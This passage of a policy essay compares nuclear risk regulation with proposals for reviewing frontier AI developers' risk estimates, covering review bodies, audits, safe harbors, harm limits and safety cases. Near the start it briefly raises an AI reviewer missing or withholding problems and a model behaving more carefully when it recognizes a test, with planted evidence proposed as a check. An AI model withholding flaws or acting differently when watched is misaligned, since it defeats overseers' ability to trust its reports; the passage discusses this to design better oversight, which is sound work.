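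Anthropic's August report already includes a review by its AI model Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised a real concern that Anthropic's training may have affected the behavior its alignment tests measure. So an AI reviewer can find fault with its developer's argument, but one good criticism does not show how many other problems the reviewer missed or withheld.

Developers could let AI models collect evidence, flag outdated entries and redo the arithmetic, since people can check all three. They could also let an AI model raise the total risk estimate immediately, but require a person to approve any reduction. A mistake by the AI model would then usually lead to an unnecessary restriction for a few weeks. This rule does not help if the AI model fails to raise an estimate that should go up, so human experts would still have to answer a sample of the questions independently, starting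 with the inputs closest to their warning values.

The developer could also plant evidence that contradicts an entry in the register, such as a false incident report, and see whether the AI model flags the entry. The developer should run the same test on another developer's model, because a model that recognizes the test may be more careful than usual.

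## Who would review, and with what powers

A restriction stays in place until reviewers finish only if someone can enforce it. The NRC can do this for American reactors because nobody may run a plant without its license. Frontier AI developers need no such license. The main 2026 proposals for reviewing them differ in how much of the NRC's authority they would recreate and who would hold it.

### What makes a plant owner answer

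A nuclear plant owner that wants a longer time limit for generator repairs needs the NRC to change the plant's license. If the agency's staff don't believe the owner's risk model, the old limit stays. The owner therefore has to persuade them, and loses money until it does. An AI developer can usually release a model while outsiders are still disputing its risk estimate, so it loses no money while the dispute continues.

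The NRC can also make an owner answer questions in writing and under oath, and its inspectors can check whether the equipment in the risk model matches the equipment in the building. Its analysts can run an owner's inputs through their own risk models, as they did in the Summer case. Without those analysts, the NRC could still have rejected Dominion's estimate, but it would have had no good way to tell whether it should.

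### What governments can do now

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers over AI developers. It can request documents and access, fine a developer and, as a last resort, have an AI model withdrawn from the European market. PPC Land (2026) reported that the Commission got access to Anthropic's Mythos by agreement with the company two months before it could enforce these powers. The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

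American reviews are formally voluntary. In May CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their unreleased models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed an order that lets developers submit models for federal review up to 30 days before release. The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026), and in September a coalition asked the president to publish the rules in a letter on ARI's website (2026).

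But in June the US government also took two AI models off the market, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls after the company worked with officials on security. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls this approach improvised and thinks neither the developers nor the government believe it is working. The government has shown that it can stop a release, but it has published no test for when it should. Dominion challenged the NRC's numbers point by point, but a developer cannot do that with unpublished criteria and can only negotiate.

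Skilled staff may be harder to get than legal powers. Thomas puts a high-quality AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year. Reviewing every update of five developers' risk models in full would take 80 people, which would cost about $80 million a year at that rate. Reviewing only the changed inputs would take five or six people and cost about $6 million a year. The companies could easily afford this, but civil-service pay scales don't allow such salaries. ARI's blueprint suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

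### A regulator that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm has to join, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. In April, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a similar body for AI. By July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had called for one too, and the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

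Supporters argue that companies have the expertise to write good rules quickly, and that compulsory membership stops careless companies from gaining an advantage over careful ones. In Thomas's July design, the body's technical staff would draft the rules and a separate staff would examine developers. AI models would have to pass safety tests before anyone used them, including the developer's own employees. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its money.

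A supervising agency built around CAISI would approve every rule the industry body wrote. It could also request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer was inadequate. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would handle large fines and suspensions of AI models already in use. This division of labor resembles the one behind the nuclear PRA standard, which engineering societies write and the NRC endorses with exceptions. But Thomas would also have the industry body do most of the examining, which the NRC has never handed over to the societies.

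Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, that would start with limited powers. Until the FARO has technical standards, each developer would follow its own published safety framework and could hire an auditor once a year to check that it had done so. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents and report confidentially to the FARO. Before releasing a materially new AI model, the developer would attest that it had followed its framework. Audits of the AI models themselves would come later. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary.

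Two of the safeguards Google proposes for companies would weaken the review. The first would limit auditors to standard documents. An auditor who saw only those would probably not have discovered that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, because the evidence was in the company's logs. The second would let a company address findings, and submit a plan for corrections, before the auditor finalizes the report. In a nuclear peer review, a promise to fix a defect does not remove the finding. If the auditor's report omitted corrected defects, the FARO might never learn that the developer in the running example had raised its estimate of the harm AI adds from $102 million to $262 million.

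### Government examiners first

ARI would have a government regulator set minimum standards and examine every covered developer from the start. It separates compliance (whether a developer follows its own framework) from adequacy (whether that framework is good enough). Google's first audits would combine the two. Government-accredited private verifiers could eventually take over much of the compliance work, but never the judgment of adequacy.

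The handover would have three phases. For each type of risk, the regulator would have to certify that enough qualified verifiers existed. In the first phase, government staff would do all the examinations. In the second, each developer would have one examination by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government would still do some of the examinations, so that its staff stayed competent and could check the verifiers' work. The NRC has its own risk models for a similar reason.

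In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to the development or use of an AI model. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

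1. Internal controls monitor what an AI model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Supporters see it as proof that the industry can govern itself. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

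The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

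The accord does not define a qualified or independent auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor, and that a firm might audit controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. The nuclear industry, by contrast, specifies how many years of experience a peer reviewer needs. The auditors' task is also narrower than reviewing a risk model, because an auditor could confirm that a filter works without asking how many criminals will switch to another AI model.

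| | Who sets the standard | Who picks and pays the reviewer | Who sees confidential evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's FINRA-style body | The body, with its supervisor's approval | The body uses its own staff, and a levy on computing pays them | The body's examiners and the supervisor | The body before release, the supervisor afterwards |
| Google's FARO | Each developer at first, the FARO later | The developer | The auditor, from set documents; the FARO gets the report | Not specified |
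| ARI's blueprint | The government | The government at first; later the developer picks one verifier, and its fees go through a government fund | Government examiners and accredited verifiers | The government, subject to the courts |
| White House accord | Each company | The company | The auditor and the board committee | The company |

### Would the industry control its reviewers?

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares industry funding with the way companies paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A board with an independent majority may not solve the problem, because its public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The paper proposes using only money from outside the industry to write the standards, while letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also proposes putting funding and access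 to AI models in the same multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least make them do it in public. He concedes that a body with perhaps a dozen members would concentrate power more than FINRA does, though its supervisor would find a dozen companies easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000.

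ARI's safeguards against capture include rotating the verifiers and capping the share of revenue that a verifier may earn from any one developer. The cap would be hard to apply at first. If there are five developers, a firm that only verifies AI developers must get at least 20 percent of its revenue from one of them. A cap below 20 percent would exclude these specialist firms and favor large auditors with other business, which may know less about AI.

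Plant owners also choose and pay their peer reviewers, but payment is a smaller problem if someone with authority, such as the NRC, can repeat the work. ARI's proposal is the strongest by that test. The strength of Thomas's proposal would depend on how many technical staff the supervisor had, and the accord gives no outsider the authority to repeat the work.

### Stopping a release without settled tests

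Reviewers who can block an AI model need a defensible reason for doing so. Nguyen and colleagues, like Cotra, think the science of testing frontier AI models is unsettled. They add that testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results and that certificates soon go out of date. They would certify a developer's procedures and monitoring instead of particular test results, and present early evaluations as provisional.

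Tests for dangerous AI models could produce many errors. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 acceptable ones, so about two thirds of the blocked releases would be mistakes, and five dangerous models would still get through. A two-week hold for further tests might be justified despite that error rate, but a permanent ban on the same evidence would be hard to defend. It would make sense to do as ARI does with its 72-hour orders, letting examiners impose short holds on weak evidence but requiring much better evidence for long ones.

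Procedural audits avoid this problem, but a developer can pass one by following a poor framework perfectly. Reviewers could at least also grade compliance with the requirements in the draft standard that can be met without new science.

Secrecy makes any challenge harder. Nguyen and colleagues note that a body with early access to every developer's AI models would be a prime target for spies, and that some of its findings would be sensitive for national security. They propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials with clearance.

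### State law in the meantime

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* treats them as a foundation for federal law, an approach Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism". The White House's legislative framework would instead override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require outside audits, EY (2026) reported.

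Companies fairly object to following different rules in each state, and only the federal government has the intelligence needed to judge some threats. But if Congress overrode state laws immediately and a federal body took two years to start work, a developer releasing an AI model every eight weeks would complete 13 releases with neither system in force.

ARI would let compliance with a federal rule satisfy a state requirement only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. States could still set stricter rules. Developers would get less uniformity than they want, but each state duty would stay in force until a federal replacement existed.

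### The nuclear regulator under pressure

All these comparisons assume that the NRC is independent. Guerra and Khlaaf argue in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the government is weakening that independence, partly to supply electricity for AI. They wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's influence and is critical of it. AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

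In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to cut its staff, approve reactors faster and rewrite many of its safety rules. One of his stated goals was to power AI data centers, according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Goes Nuclear*. The NRC also had to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that both departments have an incentive to speed up AI and lack relevant experience with such limits. Guerra and Khlaaf add that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that would supply them, which may create conflicts of interest.

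Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, accuses Trump of setting out to "hollow out the NRC" and of recombining the promotion and regulation of nuclear power, which Congress separated in 1974 (Exchange Monitor, 2026). Bradford attributes the policy to a belief that regulation makes reactors expensive, so AI is probably one of several motives. The faster approvals show that a regulator can keep its licenses, inspectors and risk models while political pressure changes how it uses them, though they do not prove that reactors have become more dangerous.

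Thomas concludes that a new AI agency would not be independent either, since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He would rely on the private body's board, whose members the president could not dismiss. That would help, but the supervisor would still approve the body's rules and budget, and could use both to apply pressure.

ARI relies on a rule that new standards may never provide a smaller margin of safety than earlier ones. Under such a rule, the NRC could drop its minimum of ten armed responders per site only if it showed that plants would stay as well protected. Regulators could still enforce a good standard weakly, so they should also publish their reasons for accepting a risk estimate.

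### Safe harbor for bad news

Even a strong, independent reviewer depends on developers for much of the evidence, and developers have reasons to withhold unfavorable estimates. A safe harbor is a rule that protects someone from penalties if they meet certain conditions, such as disclosing promptly and honestly.

Suppose a developer finds that its risk estimate was far too low. Disclosing this would cost it $50 million: $30 million in penalties and lawsuits based on the disclosure, and $20 million in delayed sales. If it keeps quiet, there is a 1 in 10 chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it $300 million. Silence costs $30 million on average, so a developer that cared only about money would say nothing. A safe harbor that removed the penalties and lawsuits would make disclosure the cheaper choice, at $20 million. Better inspections could also make disclosure cheaper than silence,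 for example by doubling the chance of discovery, which would raise the average cost of silence to $60 million.

ARI's protection for truthful disclosures would leave a developer's liability in court unchanged. Waiving the penalty of up to $1 million under California's law would make little difference, because lawsuits and lost sales could cost far more. Legislators could also bar plaintiffs from using the disclosure itself as evidence, while still letting them sue over any harm and prove their case with other evidence.

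Thomas describes a California bill, SB-813, under which private verifiers could grant the companies they approve protection from liability for harm. This would give companies a reason to seek approval, but also a reason to choose a lenient verifier, and those approved would have less reason to reduce the remaining risk. ARI rejects such immunity for developers. It would give verifiers limited protection while government examiners check the same things, and reduce that protection once others rely mainly on the verifiers' work.

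Individual employees also need protection, since they usually see a bad estimate first. ARI would protect whistleblowers by law. Thomas suggests that the industry's body could license the safety officers who sign off on evaluations. Licensing would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer.

A safe harbor could still reward a developer for not estimating its risks, because it would then have nothing to disclose. The protection should therefore apply only to developers that carry out the analyses the standard requires. It should also leave the reviewer free to act on a corrected estimate. If the developer in the running example corrected its estimated yearly loss from $123 million to $386 million, it would face no penalty for the honest mistake, but it would have to restrict the AI model until the estimate fell below the $200 million limit.

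## What a reviewed estimate can be used to decide

If a developer has to restrict an AI model until its estimated harm falls below $200 million a year, the decision is "risk-based", meaning that it depends on the estimate alone. The NRC avoids this for reactors by making "risk-informed" decisions, in which it weighs a risk estimate together with other evidence.

### The guidelines for reactors

A plant owner that wants the NRC to change its license can follow Regulatory Guide 1.174. The third revision, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets five conditions:

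1. The change complies with the regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. The plant keeps its layers of defense.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins, which allow for errors in the analysis.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change.

The numerical guidelines belong to the fourth condition.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
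|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The guidelines are ten times stricter for a large release of radiation that happens before people nearby can take shelter or leave. In the illustrative plant, a two-week generator repair adds about one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. An owner that wanted to do this kind of repair every year would be on the border between the first two rows. The NRC also tracks the combined effect of successive changes.

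NRC staff deliberately treat the boundaries in their risk guidelines as blurry, because no estimate is precise enough to put a request definitely on one side. They review requests near a boundary more closely, and the plant owner has to show that other reasonable assumptions would not change the outcome. Owners may approve some changes themselves, but they don't have this discretion, so a result above the guideline counts as a failure. AI developers approve their own releases, so any limit they apply to themselves should also be strict.

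A nuclear plant's layers of defense are a design that avoids disturbances, systems that prevent core damage, a containment building, and emergency measures such as evacuation. The plant's owner can't use a risk estimate alone to justify weakening a layer, because the layers also protect against failures that nobody foresaw and that the estimate therefore leaves out. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not remove its filters just because its risk model showed that the AI model's own refusals were enough.

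Monitoring has to reveal worsening performance long before the public is in danger. When the analysis is uncertain, the NRC expects the owner to introduce the change in stages.

### Predicted accidents and actual ones

In 2001 the NRC applied these guidelines to a decision they were not written for when it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a shutdown for an inspection of tubes that might have cracked. After the plant shut down, workers found that corrosion had badly damaged the lid of the reactor vessel.

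GAO, in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), called the risk estimate behind the decision flawed and too low. NRC (2004) replied that GAO had used the wrong number, an increase of 5 in 100,000 per year, when the agency's own figure was in the millionths and, in its view, consistent with the guide. A later NRC analysis put the chance of core damage in the year before the damage was discovered at 6 in 1,000, which is 120 times even GAO's figure. The two are not directly comparable, because the later analysis included damage that nobody knew about in 2001, but omitting that damage made the earlier estimate a poor guide to the danger. According to GAO, the NRC has since developed a process for making and documenting such decisions.

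A broader dispute is over whether risk estimates fit the world's record of accidents. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Three of the eight were at Fukushima. The French company Areva had estimated a core damage frequency of 7.08 in 10 million per year for its new EPR design. At that rate, the expected number of accidents over the whole period would have been 0.01. Raju calculated that the chance that the true rate was as low as Areva's figure was no more than 1 in 100 billion, even if reactors had become up to 50 times safer over the period.

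That calculation partly assumes its conclusion. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the historical rate, so capping the safety improvement at a factor of 50 nearly rules out that figure in advance. If safety had improved steadily by the full factor of 50, the eight accidents would fit a current rate of about 4 in 100,000 per year. The three recent meltdowns at Fukushima are evidence against such a large improvement, but they don't exclude it.

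In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, rejected all such comparisons with the accident record because they treat past and present reactors as interchangeable. The same method, applied to four assassinations in 211 years, would give an American president a 1.9 percent chance of being killed each year, 48 times a firefighter's risk of death. Regulators and owners made major changes after both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, so the old record does not represent today's plants. This is a fair objection to a simple average, but if every accident leads to changes that make the record obsolete, no accident can ever be evidence against a current estimate.

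The American data are less striking than the world's. One accident in 3,839 reactor-years gives a rate of 2.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a range from 1.4 in 100,000 to 7.8 in 10,000. Apostolakis reported that the owners' estimates for 61 reactors averaged 4.7 in 100,000, which is within that range. If that average had been the true rate throughout, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 1 in 6. The record is therefore strong evidence against taking Areva's figure literally, but it can neither confirm nor refute the American estimates.

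*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) mentions a second complaint made after Fukushima, that no PRA had predicted the accident. The NRC answers that PRAs assess possibilities and do not predict the future. This does not address the criticism that analysts underestimate shared causes of failure. According to Raju, the tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup generators. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion. Wortman (2021) goes further, arguing that PRA cannot represent the dependence between initiating events and a reactor's protections, and that regulators should not use core damage frequency because the resulting estimates are too optimistic. That would also rule out comparing two versions of the same plant, where part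 of the bias may cancel out.

### What review adds

Estimates can also differ greatly between countries. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 Japanese reactors with 26 American ones of the same generation and broadly similar safety design. The Japanese estimates averaged 2.5 in a million per year and the American ones 24 in a million. An earlier assessment found that one major type of safety facility added after Fukushima only about halves the frequency. Narukawa and colleagues think much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of data and modeling assumptions, including lower failure rates for some equipment.

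The study did not test whether American peer review caused the higher figures, and a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Review can make estimates easier to compare. In the study's data, the totals for the twin plants Wolf Creek and Callaway are within a factor of two of each other. Before there was a standard, Lochbaum found that the two plants' estimates for particular events differed by 10 to 20 times. Those earlier figures were not totals, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the standard and peer review helped.

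Reviewers can find a missing shared cause or an unsupported failure rate, but they cannot check the total against accidents that have not happened. They will probably also miss anything their whole profession overlooks. A good review therefore gives more reason to trust a comparison between two estimates than to trust either total.

### Four uses for an AI risk estimate

NRC staff demand more of a risk model the more a decision depends on it. The main uses of an AI risk estimate, from least to most demanding, are these:

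| Use | What has to be right | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weak safeguards | The steps of each scenario and the safeguards at each step | Most of the numbers |
| Comparing two AI models | Every input that differs between them, and the formula | Inputs that multiply both estimates equally |
| Setting the strength of safeguards | The harm that each safeguard prevents | Harm that the safeguards don't affect |
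| Clearing a release against a harm limit | The total, including an allowance for missing scenarios | Only errors too small to move the total across the limit |

A developer could use a rough risk model to find weak safeguards. If only one filter prevents a criminal from getting a dangerous answer, the developer can see the problem without knowing how many criminals there are.

In an earlier example, a new AI model raised attackers' chance of success at each step from 0.45 to 0.60, which multiplied the loss by about 3.2. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of criminals, but it does depend on the formula. If the steps are fully dependent, the ratio is only 1.3.

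Deciding how strong safeguards should be requires better estimates. In the running example, peer review lowered the estimated savings from better filters from $60 million a year to $14 million. If the filters cost $30 million a year, the developer should have bought them according to the first estimate but not the second.

### A limit of $200 million

Suppose a regulator forbids the release of an AI model that would add more than $200 million a year to small firms' ransomware losses. Earlier examples applied a limit of this size to the total loss, but this one excludes losses from crime that would happen without AI.

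The developer estimates losses of $123 million with AI and $21 million without it, so AI adds about $102 million and the release passes. The government's reference model gives $300 million with AI, which is $279 million above the same $21 million baseline, so the release fails. The whole difference between the two estimates comes from three of the four steps in an attack.

| Government figures that survive review | Harm added by AI | Result |
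|---|---|---|
| None | $102 million | Passes |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | $130 million | Passes |
| Also disabling the backups | $186 million | Passes |
| Also locking the files | $279 million | Fails |

The $21 million figure assumes independent steps and the government's figure does not, but correcting this would hardly help the developer. Even if criminals without AI succeeded as often as those with it, in one attempt out of ten, they would cause only $100 million of damage. AI would still add $200 million by bringing in more criminals and more attempts.

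Averaging the two results gives about $190 million, which would allow the release. The NRC's approach is stricter, because it compares average values with its guidelines but also expects the owner to test reasonable alternatives that would make the result worse. The government's figures would count as a reasonable alternative because they come from tests and insurers' records, so the developer would not yet have shown that it meets the limit. The developer could release the AI model to vetted customers while reviewers examine more break-ins.

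### Should such a number stop a release?

The critics' best argument is that setting a limit makes people trust a rough calculation more than they should. Raju objects to vendors who state the risk of a meltdown to two decimal places, and gives an example from aviation. When Boeing sought certification for its 787, it estimated that the batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000.

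An AI estimate may also be a lower bound. If the scenarios in the risk model account for only three quarters of the harm, the total is $248 million, not the $186 million in the table. Rare, very large losses add to the underestimate. Touzet and colleagues note that common methods for putting cyber risk in money terms often assume that extreme losses are rare and that factors are independent, which can understate the worst outcomes.

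A limit also gives the developer an estimate to aim for. If the developer reduced each of the reference model's seven inputs by 5 percent, no reviewer could confidently call any one of those changes wrong, but together they would lower the added harm from $279 million to about $190 million.

Raju suspects that the nuclear industry doesn't believe its own figures, because suppliers that called accidents extremely unlikely refused to accept liability for them in India. The refusal doesn't prove this, since the suppliers may also have feared that a future government would ignore the legal cap on damages. But asking an AI developer to insure the harm it calls unlikely would be a useful test of its confidence.

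Supporters of numerical limits can reply that someone still has to decide about the release, and that without a number the decision may depend on a word such as "low". A reviewer who disputes the $102 million can look for evidence about the three probabilities that matter. If several developers use the same method, a regulator can also compare their claims.

A number is also harder to reinterpret. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between two risk reports, and described a speed-up close to two as "less than twofold". A developer could still evade a dollar limit by redefining the scenario, so the regulator would have to set the scope and method before seeing the result. It would also have to state whether the limit applies to each AI model, each company or the whole industry.

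The critics are right that a passing result doesn't prove a release is safe, but the supporters are also right that a limit makes a high estimate harder to dismiss. A sensible rule would therefore block unrestricted release when the estimate is above the limit, until the developer reduced the harm or corrected the estimate through review. An estimate below the limit would be only one condition for release, alongside working layers of safeguards and a monitoring plan. This rule suits common cybercrime, where loss records can eventually reveal an inaccurate estimate. For biological weapons there are no such records, and a developer could get below the limit just by assuming that very few people would attempt an attack.

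### Fixed rules for intolerable outcomes

For dangers like that, Touzet and colleagues would add rules that don't depend on probability. Reactor designers have to show that the core would survive a major break in a coolant pipe even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the most critical moment of takeoff. A manufacturer can't avoid either requirement by arguing that the event is unlikely.

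Touzet and colleagues outline an approach for AI in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying an AI model for release. Fixed requirements would cover outcomes that society will not accept at any estimated probability. Policymakers would decide how much risk to tolerate, since this is not a technical question.

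It is difficult to prove that an AI model meets a fixed requirement. Nobody can yet derive a model's behavior from its internal structure the way nuclear engineers can calculate how a pipe break unfolds. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

Until then, regulators would have to base prohibitions on conditions that someone can test. "No AI model may contribute to a pandemic" states the aim but includes no condition an examiner can check. A rule could instead specify an adversary, as the NRC does for plant security, and forbid release if testers with the same skills and resources get past the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The developer could not overturn a failed test by estimating that few criminals are as skilled as the testers.

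### Arguing for safety as a whole

Another approach is to have the developer make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that British nuclear operators have used safety cases since 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. A safety case can cover things that are hard to express as a number, such as how well staff respond to warnings.

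Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for AI start too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found no dangerous behavior. Aircraft engineers also test engines, but their safety case depends mainly on design decisions made over years to reduce the chance of harm. A safety case that an AI developer writes just before release can easily become "paper safety", a formality that confirms a decision already made.

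Confidence in a conclusion also falls with each additional claim it depends on. Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight claims. If eight claims are independent and a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each, the reviewer should be only about 66 percent confident that all eight are true.

Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case does not aim to find every scenario or estimate how likely each one is, and they think risk models should supply evidence for the safety case. In the running example, the developer's safety case would include the claim that "this AI model adds less than $200 million a year to ransomware losses." If reviewers accepted all three of the government's disputed figures, the developer would have to withdraw that claim, however convincing the rest of the argument was.
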